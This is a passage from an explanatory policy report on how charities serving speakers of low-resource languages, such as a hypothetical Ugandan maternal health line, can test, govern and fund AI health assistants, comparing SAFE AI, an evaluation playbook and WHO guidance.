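If the charity rents a commercial model, it should get the supplier's language coverage in writing. The contract should also include the right to audit, notice of changes to the model and the right to delay updates. McElhinney and colleagues say an organisation should treat a supplier's refusal of the core terms as a reason not to buy. A charity serving 8,000 women probably can't get a large AI company to rewrite its contract, though several charities negotiating together might.

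A charity that uses an open-weight model has no supplier to sign an agreement with, so it has to do its own monitoring and decide how to withdraw the model if it causes harm. But the model doesn't change unless the charity changes it, so the results of a Juba Arabic test stay valid for longer.

Just before launch, the charity publishes a summary of its card. It also tells women, in their own languages and through channels they already use, what the assistant does and how to complain. After launch, staff should review samples of its answers every month and reassess the whole system at least every three months. A model update or a significant change in the population should prompt an immediate review. If Dinka-speaking refugees arrived, for example, the charity's evidence would no longer cover all its users. Staff must report suspected harm to the accountable person within 24 hours.

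The fourth gate is a series of reviews that lasts for as long as the system runs. After each review, the charity can continue, make a small adjustment, ask the supplier for a fix, pause the service or close it.

The card has space for accuracy, known limitations and the languages the charity used to inform people. Organisations are supposed to record significant language problems on it, but the template has no row for results by language. The Ugandan charity could enter 71% for accuracy and leave readers unaware that most of the Nuer answers were unacceptable.

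### The price of an outside check

SAFE AI does not yet include a minimum set of tests for each tier or any performance thresholds, which McElhinney and colleagues leave to a second phase. For now, a charity applying the framework chooses most of its own tests and pass marks, although it records the results in a form that outsiders could inspect.

Outside inspections are expensive. McElhinney and colleagues cite a May 2025 estimate of £100,000 to £150,000 for one thorough six-week engagement. Spread across 8,000 women, that is £12.50 to £18.75 each. The Mulago Foundation estimates that PROMPTS costs about $2.50 per mother in total.

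A cheaper approach combines the supplier's evidence with the charity's own sample tests and a review by another charity or a university. The guidance describes this as realistic for many Tier 2 systems but requires independent verification for Tier 3. A small maternal health line is in Tier 3, which has the most expensive checks, because its mistakes can do the most damage.

### Four levels of evaluation

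A charity that follows SAFE AI still has to work out how to test its system. The Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026) gives more help with this. The centre, a think tank, brought together 30 experts in fields including computer science, economics and gender studies. Its policy brief divides evaluation into four levels:

1. **Model:** does the AI system work as intended?
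2. **Product:** do people use the service and come back?
3. **User:** does it change what people think, feel or do?
4. **Impact:** does it improve outcomes such as health, learning or income?

For each level, the brief describes a minimum that any organisation should try to meet. At Level 1, the team chooses two or three success criteria, including at least one measure of safety, and sets a pass mark before deployment. It then collects at least 30 to 50 test items that cover varied and important uses, and has experts review the system's answers as the system changes. The full process adds red-teaming and automated scoring.

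The Ugandan charity's test items might include heavy bleeding, a newborn with a fever, a question about paracetamol and a request for clinic hours. A midwife who reads Juba Arabic could judge whether each answer recognises an emergency and gives correct advice. The results could serve as evidence at SAFE AI's third gate.

The brief calls for diverse test items but not for separate results by language. A charity could write all 50 items in English and still meet the wording. If it divided them evenly among three languages, each would have about 17, and a system that answered all 17 correctly in one language could still fail about one time in six in wider use. A test this small can't show that a system is safe, though it can identify an obviously bad one.

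### Why engagement is not enough

Level 2 measures activation (whether someone has used the service once) and retention (whether they use it repeatedly). These figures are useful because even a safe assistant helps only if people use it. But the Center for Global Development warns that AI can sound fluent while giving inaccurate or harmful answers, and that students can use a tutoring app heavily without learning.

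Bad answers can also increase use. A woman may send three more messages because she didn't understand the first reply, or return because the assistant wrongly told her that her symptoms were normal. The simulated patients in *SIM-UT* got this kind of false reassurance when they played down their symptoms.

Average retention can also hide a language problem. Suppose 900 Juba Arabic speakers and 100 Nuer speakers try a service, and 60% of the Juba Arabic speakers return but only 10% of the Nuer speakers do. Overall retention is 55%, close to the 60% for Juba Arabic speakers alone. The 90 Nuer speakers who left won't appear in a later survey of active users.

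The minimum for Level 2 includes an A/B test, in which different users receive different versions of the service and the team compares their engagement. If one version tells women to go to a clinic and the other gives a comforting but unsafe answer that keeps them chatting, the unsafe version could get higher engagement. A charity should therefore run every new version through its Level 1 safety test before comparing engagement.

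Level 3 comes closer to detecting harm because it requires at least an early warning of harm and a check against information from outside the service. For example, the Ugandan charity could call women whom the assistant had told to seek urgent care and ask whether they went and what happened.

Level 4 requires a comparison group and enough people to measure the main outcomes, both overall and in important subgroups. The brief gives gender and geography as examples of subgroups, and a multilingual service should add language. The brief also recommends testing one frozen version or a small number of versions, because results may not apply after the model changes. The Kenyan Level 4 trial had nearly 10,000 patients but still could not establish whether the tool reduced treatment failures. A charity with 8,000 users is unlikely to get a clearer result, so it would learn more from careful work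 at Levels 1 and 3.

### How the standards compare

The World Health Organization's 2024 guidance on large multimodal models is aimed more at governments and developers. These models can take in more than one kind of data, such as text and images. The guidance recommends that governments require independent audits after release when a health model is used on a large scale. The auditors should publish their results and break them down by type of user, for example by age, race or disability. In a country such as Uganda, it would make sense to break them down by language too.

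| | SAFE AI | Generative AI Evaluation Playbook | WHO guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it binds | Nobody, unless a funder or contract requires it | Nobody, unless a funder or contract requires it | Nobody, until a government adopts it |
| What to test | The whole system, including in users' languages; no set tests or pass marks | At least one safety measure on 30–50 items; no separate results by language | Effects on users after large-scale release |
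| Who checks | The organisation itself; independent verification for Tier 3 | The organisation's own experts; ideally outsiders at Level 4 | Independent auditors |
| Are results published? | A summary of the card, before launch | Not part of the minimum | Yes, by type of user |
| Cost | One or two days' work for Tier 1; £100,000–150,000 for a thorough outside check | No overall figure | Depends on the rules a government adopts |

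A charity can use SAFE AI and the playbook together, since SAFE AI mostly covers who decides and when, and the playbook mostly covers how to measure. The WHO's approach would make audits more independent, because the deployer would not decide whether one happened. But it applies after release and to large-scale deployments, so the first few thousand users of a small Nuer or Hausa service could go without its protection.

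SAFE AI is meant for humanitarian organisations, but a health ministry could also use it. Its questions about language, complaints and responsibility would need little change. The ministry has more power than most charities to insist on contract terms, and could require every supplier to submit results for each language.

### Little evidence of adoption

CDAC Network provides a glossary, briefing notes and a guide to working with communities alongside SAFE AI, but its list of resources includes no completed transparency cards. A shared collection of cards is planned for the second phase. Until then, the network asks organisations to send it the cards they publish.

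There is also no independent audit service yet. McElhinney and colleagues write that the first phase makes organisations' work "transparent but not yet independent". In August, CDAC Network still described independent assurance as the next step. The plan is to share the costs and make checks free for organisations in the Global South, which would remove much of the burden on a service like the Ugandan one, but this depends on donor funding.

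The playbook has closer links to working services. Its named contributors include staff of Jacaranda Health, Digital Green and Penda Health, all of which run AI tools described earlier. Their involvement suggests the advice is practical, but it doesn't show that any of these organisations has met the minimum at every level or in every language.

### What funders can require

Funders could turn this voluntary advice into conditions that charities have to meet. McElhinney and colleagues suggest five points at which they can do so:

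- With the proposal, they can ask for the risk tier and a plain description of the service.
- During design, they can ask for the impact assessment.
- Before the system is built, they can check that contracts include audit rights.
- At launch, they can ask for proof that staff really do correct the AI and that complaints reach someone.
- Later, they can look for signs of harm and, if necessary, make closing the system a condition of further money.

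Few funders appear to have gone that far. McElhinney and colleagues report that pooled funds and grants passed from one organisation to another carry no conditions on how AI is governed. These are the grants most likely to reach small local groups. In the framework's foreword, two directors at Britain's foreign ministry urge other donors to adopt it but do not say that the ministry's own grants will require it.

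Conditions without funding, like an unfunded legal duty, could lead a small charity to stop supporting Nuer. McElhinney, Mazumder and Tjalve (2026) argue in *The governance gap in humanitarian AI* that smaller organisations can't manage this alone and that, without shared checks, AI capability will follow funding. A donor could instead pay fluent speakers once to write test questions in Juba Arabic and let all its grantees use them. Each charity would still have to test its own system and pay someone to read the answers.

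The funders of the $60 million Evidence for AI in Health initiative could do this on a larger scale. If they paid only for outcome trials (Level 4), services might still lack good Level 1 tests in their users' languages. The funders could require safety results for each language before a trial begins, include the cost of that testing in the grant, and publish the test questions for other services to use.

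## What minimum standard should apply where the alternative is little or no service?

Whether an imperfect assistant in Hausa is acceptable depends partly on what it replaces. A relative standard compares the assistant with the advice people get now, so an assistant that makes regular mistakes could pass if most users would otherwise get no answer. A fixed standard sets limits that apply however poor the alternative is. Neither works well alone. Requiring the assistant to meet a short list of fixed requirements, and then comparing it with existing care, addresses most of the objections to both.

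### The case for comparing with what people have now

Eleni Linos, who directs Stanford's Center for Digital Health, argues in Stanford University's *Gen AI’s potential to transform global medical care* (2025) that the standard for a chatbot depends on the care already available. Someone with a good doctor down the street can expect a lot of it, but for someone who faces a nine-month wait, "what counts as good enough is different". *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a test of AI triage in Nigerian primary care, found systematic failures but cautions against treating them as a case against deployment. Health workers there often have no decision support, and a flawed model may still be much better than none.

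*When Does NOT Using AI in LMIC Healthcare Become Unethical?* (Vota, 2025) argues that withholding AI will soon be as indefensible as denying any other life-saving treatment. The argument applies where AI "demonstrably outperforms available alternatives", which is hard to show. Vota relies mostly on studies of diagnostic accuracy, but in the Kenyan trial, better treatment plans did not clearly reduce treatment failures.

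Delaying a launch can harm people. Suppose 1,000 women a month have a danger sign in pregnancy, and 400 of them would go to a clinic without any advice. An assistant persuades 200 of the other 600 to go, but falsely reassures 20 of the 400, who then stay home, so 180 more women reach a clinic each month. If fixing the false reassurance delayed the launch by six months, 1,080 fewer women would reach a clinic. The improved version would need four and a half years to make up the difference. But if the assistant persuaded only 10 women and falsely reassured 20, 10 more women would reach a clinic for each month of delay. The charity can't know which case applies until it tests the assistant.

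Strict rules for charities may also leave people with something worse. *The generative illusion* (2025) describes general chatbots as already working like triage systems for people with few other options, because they are free, fast and available in many languages. If a ministry blocks a maternal health line, some women will instead ask a general chatbot with no nurse supporting it.

For many patients, though, the alternative is poor care rather than no care, and an assistant could improve that care or make it worse. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that 60% of the deaths that health care could prevent in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who had already reached the health system. A fair comparison should also include what else the money could buy. *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence for Public Health Systems in Africa* (2026), a review, found no randomised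 evaluation in Africa showing that an AI tool improved health outcomes. It recommends weighing AI against wider use of proven, simpler tools.

### What the HIV trials taught

Medical researchers had a similar dispute in the 1990s. In 1994, the ACTG 076 trial showed that the drug AZT reduced transmission of HIV from mother to baby, but the treatment was too expensive and complex for most poor countries. Researchers then tested shorter, cheaper courses in Africa, Asia and the Caribbean, and gave some women a placebo. *Can context justify an ethical double standard for clinical research* (Landes, 2005) recounts that the US agencies funding the trials defended the placebo on the grounds that women at those sites normally received no preventive drug. Paul Lurie, a critic, warned that as many as 1,002 babies would die of avoidable infections.

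The researchers also had a practical reason. According to *It is not just about “the trial”*, they feared that comparing a cheaper treatment with the full one could lead them to reject it for being less effective, even if it worked. A ministry could make the same mistake by requiring a Hausa assistant to match a specialist.

Landes replies that the trials' supporters said they didn't need to give the women taking part the full treatment because local care was so poor, not that they couldn't afford it. The same distinction matters for AI. A small charity may be unable to pay for a safety test in Chichewa, but a large developer that skips the test is making a choice.

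The trials also showed how easily researchers can get the comparison wrong. Brock's *Ethical Issues in Clinical Trials in Third World Countries* describes PETRA, a later trial in which one group took the drugs only during labour. The transmission rate in that group was 15.7%, against 16.5% in PETRA's own placebo group, so the treatment had done almost nothing. It would have looked like a success if compared with the 25.5% in ACTG 076's untreated group. A charity that assumes women currently get no advice could likewise credit its assistant with help that a midwife or neighbour was already giving.

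Research ethics guidelines have never agreed on one rule. The 2000 version of the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's ethics code, called for comparison with the best current treatment. *Microbicides Development Programme*, a paper on an HIV prevention trial in Tanzania, reports that several later guidelines differed. Britain's Nuffield Council on Bioethics preferred a universal standard where appropriate, and otherwise the best treatment available in the national public health system.

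The Nuffield fallback suggests a useful middle position for AI. *For the Common Good* (London, 2022) distinguishes the care that people in a place actually get from the care they should get there, and rejects a single global standard as "fundamentally confused". On this approach, a Swahili assistant in Kenya would have to follow Kenya's own guidance on bleeding in pregnancy, even where clinics often fail to, but would not have to match a hospital in London.

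### The case for a fixed floor

One model can repeat the same mistake for everyone who asks the same question. If 100 nurses each give wrong advice 1% of the time, their mistakes will fall partly on different questions, and colleagues may notice some of them. A model with the same error rate could be wrong every time someone mentions a particular local poison. Supporters of faster deployment can reply that a developer can correct the model once for everyone, but someone must first notice and report the error.

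*Power, governance, and accountability in humanitarian artificial intelligence* (Vinck and Pham, 2026) argues that humanitarian organisations should generally not use AI that lacks genuine safeguards. If a system helps decide who receives aid, people must be able to appeal, and staff must have the authority to reverse the decision. These protections are needed even where the alternative is no service, because a family wrongly refused food aid still goes without food, even if the decision was made faster.

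In a comment on Vota's essay, Chris Zielinski writes that a person should always manage AI, because patients can seek redress for a doctor's mistakes but AI can't take responsibility for its own. Zielinski then asks how much staff time the AI saves if a physician has to be present. For a phone line, that depends on how many questions need a nurse.

A low standard can also last much longer than anyone intended. *Researchers' First Duty Is to the Participants* (Srinivasan, Loff and colleagues, 2016) criticises a trial of cervical cancer screening in Mumbai that began in 1997, followed women until 2015 and included a group with no screening. The paper says many studies had already confirmed that the method could detect the disease. An AI service approved under a temporary low standard could keep it for years unless the approval has an end date.

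*Better to Exploit than to Neglect?*, an article on international clinical research, argues that, contrary to some defenders of low standards, a voluntary deal that benefits both sides can be worse than leaving poor people alone. Its reason is that the stronger party may take advantage of unjust conditions and so become complicit in them. This objection is strongest against a company that gains revenue or data from an untested service, and weaker against a charity that gains nothing and would run the tests if someone paid for them.

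Human rights law offers some support to each side. *Medical artificial intelligence and the right to health* (Prince, Ong and colleagues, 2026) argues that governments have a duty not to restrict useful medical AI unnecessarily. It also argues that people in rich and poor countries are owed the same standard of health, although poorer countries may take longer to reach it, and warns that bad care can be worse than none. A country could therefore allow a limited service now, but it should set a date for improving it.

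A purely relative test also has a logical flaw. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) uses three tuberculosis treatments to show that pairwise comparisons can be circular. Treatment B can be less harmful than A, and C less harmful than B, yet C more harmful than A. The invented scores below, where higher is better, show how something similar could happen to a health line.

| Users | Phone line only | First assistant | Second assistant |
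|---|---|---|---|
| Town | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Nearby villages | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Remote villages | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Replacing the phone line with the first assistant helps two of the three groups, and so does replacing the first assistant with the second. But after both changes, two of the three groups are worse off than they were with the phone line. Sawant and Stensrud recommend comparing expected outcomes instead, which can't rank the options in a circle. Here, the average score is 2 for all three services, so neither change was an improvement by that measure. A fixed floor would add protection for the group that loses most, because an average can hide that group's loss.

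Lucas and colleagues propose universal limits for grave harms, such as instructions for weapons, and would let communities define the rest. This answers the objection that global standards impose Western values, but it does not address the main danger on a health line. The minimum standard for such a service should also require a test in each language offered, correct handling of known emergencies, a way to reach a person, and someone with the power to switch the model off.

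### The price of a clean sample

Most of those requirements cost little compared with showing that harmful answers are rare. Suppose a fluent reviewer reads *n* randomly chosen conversations and finds no harmful response. The 3/*n* limit used for the Kenyan trial applies here too. It comes from the chance of such a clean sample, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the true share of harmful conversations. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

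(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A team therefore needs about 3,000 conversations in each language to show that the rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. Reading them at five minutes each takes 250 hours.

This would cost about $4,750 to $13,500 per language at the $19 to $54 an hour that reviewers earned for RTP-LX, or about $27,500 at the Rwandan clinicians' rate of $9.17 an answer.

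The calculation also assumes that reviewers catch every harmful answer. If they catch only 80%, the bound rises to 3/(0.8*n*), and the team needs 3,750 conversations. If they catch every harmful answer and find one in the sample, the team needs about 4,700. Requiring 3,000 conversations with no harmful answers would be harsh, because a service with a true rate of 1 in 5,000, a fifth of the limit, would fail 45% of the time. Letting the team fix the problem and read more conversations would be fairer.

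A smaller sample of 300 answers takes 25 hours to check and, if it contains no errors, puts the upper bound on the error rate at 1%. That is too high for a model that answers thousands of women on its own, but it may be low enough to let nurses start using its drafts.

### Why rare dangers need their own tests

A random sample of conversations contains few emergencies. Suppose 1 in 500 conversations concerns heavy bleeding after birth, and the model gives dangerous advice in a tenth of those. The overall rate of harm is then 1 in 5,000, so the service meets the 1-in-1,000 limit despite how often it fails in these emergencies. A random sample of 3,000 conversations would also have a 55% chance of containing no such mistake.

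The team can instead write 300 realistic messages about heavy bleeding. If the model handles them all safely, its failure rate on such messages is probably below 1%. Since only 1 conversation in 500 concerns bleeding, that means fewer than 1 dangerous bleeding answer in 50,000 conversations. To support the same bound by random sampling, the team would have to read 150,000 conversations, which would take 12,500 hours.

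Targeted tests cover only the dangers that somebody thought of, and staff may write clearer messages than a frightened user would. Random samples can reveal problems nobody expected, such as a local medicine that the model mistakes for a food. A service needs both and should repeat them after any significant change to the model.

### Who should pay

Developers are best placed to test what every service in a language needs, including whether the model understands the language and refuses seriously harmful requests. Song and colleagues propose measurable thresholds for language support, from reading the script, through comprehension and following instructions, to full safety monitoring. Lucas and colleagues want developers to state which languages they support and publish the rates of successful attacks and false refusals for each. They suggest testing about 20 to 25 languages, with at least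 two from each of the classes Joshi and colleagues use to group languages by available data. That would show whether safety declines as data becomes scarcer, but the sample might leave out Luganda, and a Luganda service would then have no results for its own language.

A developer also can't test a Ugandan charity's referral numbers or its nurses' response times. In Goldstein's podcast, *Where AI Meets Development with Temina Madon and Han Sheng Chia*, Chia, of the Center for Global Development, says how to divide the work between technology companies and local organisations is an open question. A sensible split would make developers responsible for the language and deployers for the service, with each publishing its results.

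Charities can share the cost of test questions and reviewers. Suppose a good set of Hausa health questions costs $20,000 to write, and reviewing one service's answers costs $5,000. Ten charities working separately would spend $250,000. If they shared the questions, they would spend $70,000, or $7,000 each. They should keep some questions private, since a developer could train a model on the published ones. A shared pool of reviewers would also let a small charity hire a Hausa-speaking midwife for a week instead of a year.

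Temina Madon, who heads the Agency Fund, suggests taxing each request to a company's models once the company has raised more than $100 million. The tax would fund products for people the market neglects. At a hundredth of a cent per request, 275 million requests would raise the $27,500 needed for a clinician's review. Chia suggests giving credits to organisations that contribute data in minority languages or use AI for social purposes. Credits would make it cheaper for a charity to run a model, but the charity would still need money to pay a reviewer.

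Funders could act sooner than legislators. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) found fewer than 20 published independent audits and assessments of deployed systems across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia in ten years. They estimate that about a dozen institutions provide most of the $350 million to $600 million a year in dedicated funding for AI in development. They know of none that makes independent evaluation a binding condition, and they want funders to require it and include it in each grant. One per cent of that money would pay for roughly 125 to 220 reviews by clinicians, with each review covering 3,000 answers.

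The experience of their own organisation, Eticas, shows why funders should also require audits to be published. In 2020, Eticas completed an audit of a Latin American system that scored 3.9 million children for risk. The system's headline score for ranking children was 0.94 out of 1, but at the threshold in use it missed about one in four of the children whom the authorities later separated from their families. The institutions that commissioned the report never released it. Eticas carries out audits, so it would gain if funders required them, and the paper gives no price for an audit, only describing its own budgets as modest. The estimate of £100,000 to £150,000 for a thorough outside check suggests that funders should reserve full audits for larger or riskier services.

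A deployer should have to show that its service is safe enough, but a developer or funder with far more money should help pay for the evidence. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, a 2026 paper on legal liability, warns that copying rich countries' liability rules could reduce access where doctors are scarcest. It also warns that weak rules let developers test risky products on poor patients and leave those patients with the consequences.

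### Releasing a service in stages

A ban until the evidence exists would protect users from a bad model, but a new service has no real conversations to sample until somebody uses it. Trevor Mundel of the Gates Foundation supports a slower approach because early errors could destroy trust and set AI back much further, according to Gawel (2026), in *Can we all get on the same page with AI?*. Staged release lets a charity move slowly without leaving people unanswered:

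1. The team runs the targeted tests and fixes what it can before launch.
2. The model drafts replies, and a nurse checks each one before sending it. The team records every dangerous draft.
3. The model answers low-risk questions alone once its record on them meets the limit. Nurses still handle the rest and check a random sample.
4. The team adds subjects one at a time, and goes back a stage after a serious error or a major change to the model.

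The second stage provides the random sample with little extra work, because nurses are already reading the drafts. Chia describes a similar arrangement for farming, in which extension workers read a chatbot's replies to farmers and correct errors. A service that receives 100 questions a day would collect 3,000 in a month, but one that receives five a day would need more than a year and a half. A service in a very small language may therefore have to keep a person involved for much longer.

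Human review protects users only if reviewers can do it properly. Vinck and Pham say reviewers need the authority to intervene, an understanding of the system's limits and access to records of its inputs and outputs. Even then, they may miss mistakes, as health workers in Kenya and Nigeria often did. A charity can measure how many mistakes reviewers catch by adding 50 deliberately wrong drafts to the queue and making sure the software can't send them. If nurses catch 40, the team should use a catch rate of 80% when calculating its upper bound.

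### If a developer drops the language

If a developer must pay for tests before claiming to support Hausa, it may stop making the claim. The cost of a test doesn't shrink with the market, so developers would probably drop claims for the lowest-revenue languages first. How often this would happen is unknown, but there is a cautionary example in medical research. *The Surfaxin Trial and The Ethics of Exploitation in Global Clinical Research* discusses a drug trial planned in Latin America for newborns with breathing problems. The trial did not go ahead there after critics called it exploitative, and the thesis examines whether that charge justified denying infants treatment they would not otherwise have had.

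A model will usually keep answering in a language after its developer drops official support for it, so dropping support is different from cancelling a trial. People already use Llama 3.1 in many languages that Meta doesn't officially support. If a rule covered only the languages a developer officially supports, the developer could avoid the tests by dropping Hausa while Hausa speakers went on using the model.

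Regulators could reduce that incentive by basing the duty on actual use. A company with more than a set number of Hausa users, for example, would have to publish a basic test or state that it had done none, whether or not it listed the language. For open-weight models, whose developers can't count users, regulators could instead count the known public services that use the model. Madon's tax would also help, because a company would owe the same amount per request in any language and so would save nothing by removing Hausa from its list.

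If a developer withdraws, a charity should have time to move its users. A contract could require the developer to give six months' notice and keep the old version available during that time. Charities that use open-weight models can keep their copy, but they will need money to maintain it. A funder that imposes a strict standard should set aside some of that money in advance. Otherwise, women may lose a supervised service and turn to an untested chatbot.
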